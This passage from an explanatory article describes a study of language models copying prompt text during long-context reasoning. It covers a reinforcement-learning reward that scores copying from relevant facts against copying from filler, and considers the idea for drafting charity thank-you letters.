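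Heavy copying was correlated with wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 55–64% of problems right when its ten-token overlap was below 40%. At higher overlaps, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to over 58,000. The pattern held among problems with the same number of steps, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Still, the copying may be a result of the model's failure on a problem rather than the cause.

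Fang and colleagues also found that right answers tended to come with more copying from the relevant facts and less from the filler. They therefore used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with this reward:

$$R=R_{\text{acc}}+0.1\,O_{\text{key}}-0.3\,O_{\text{dist}}$$

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus 0.1 times the output's three-token overlap with the relevant facts, minus 0.3 times its overlap with the rest of the prompt. A correct answer with overlaps of 40% and 20% gets 1 + 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.98. If the model answers correctly but copies filler, with overlaps of 10% and 70%, the reward falls to 0.80. A right answer always gets at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.1, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up accuracy to avoid copying.

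Three Qwen3.5 models were trained on 3,200 problems. The table compares their average scores on separate long-text benchmarks with the scores from the same training without the two overlap terms.

| Model | Up to 32,000 tokens, accuracy reward only | With overlap terms | Up to 128,000 tokens, accuracy reward only | With overlap terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 78.5 | 81.3 | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| 27B | 80.6 | 82.1 | 75.3 | 77.4 |
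| 35B | 80.2 | 82.3 | 73.4 | 76.2 |

In the 35-billion-parameter model, the overlap terms reduced copying from 35.7% to 27.0% on one benchmark and from 27.2% to 22.6% on another. The model's reasoning became 15–26% shorter.

Neither term worked alone. For the 9-billion-parameter model on the shorter texts, rewarding overlap with the relevant facts lowered the average from 78.5 to 73.4, and penalising overlap with everything else lowered it to 72.0. The penalty alone apparently discouraged useful copying too.

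These results don't carry over directly to reused examples. The model was copying source material that it needed to consult, and it did so in its reasoning, which the user may never see. A model might quote the whole boiler letter while planning and still write a good new one. An example also differs from filler because the model has to learn layout and tone from it without repeating its sentences.

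The split reward could still suit the charity's problem. A developer could reward overlap between the finished letter and the notes about the new donor, and penalise overlap with the old letter's sentences. Fang and colleagues exempt any run of tokens that occurs in both parts of the prompt, so the charity's name would not be penalised if it also appeared in the notes. The accuracy term would be harder to replace. A thank-you letter has no single right answer, so a human or another model would have to score each draft.
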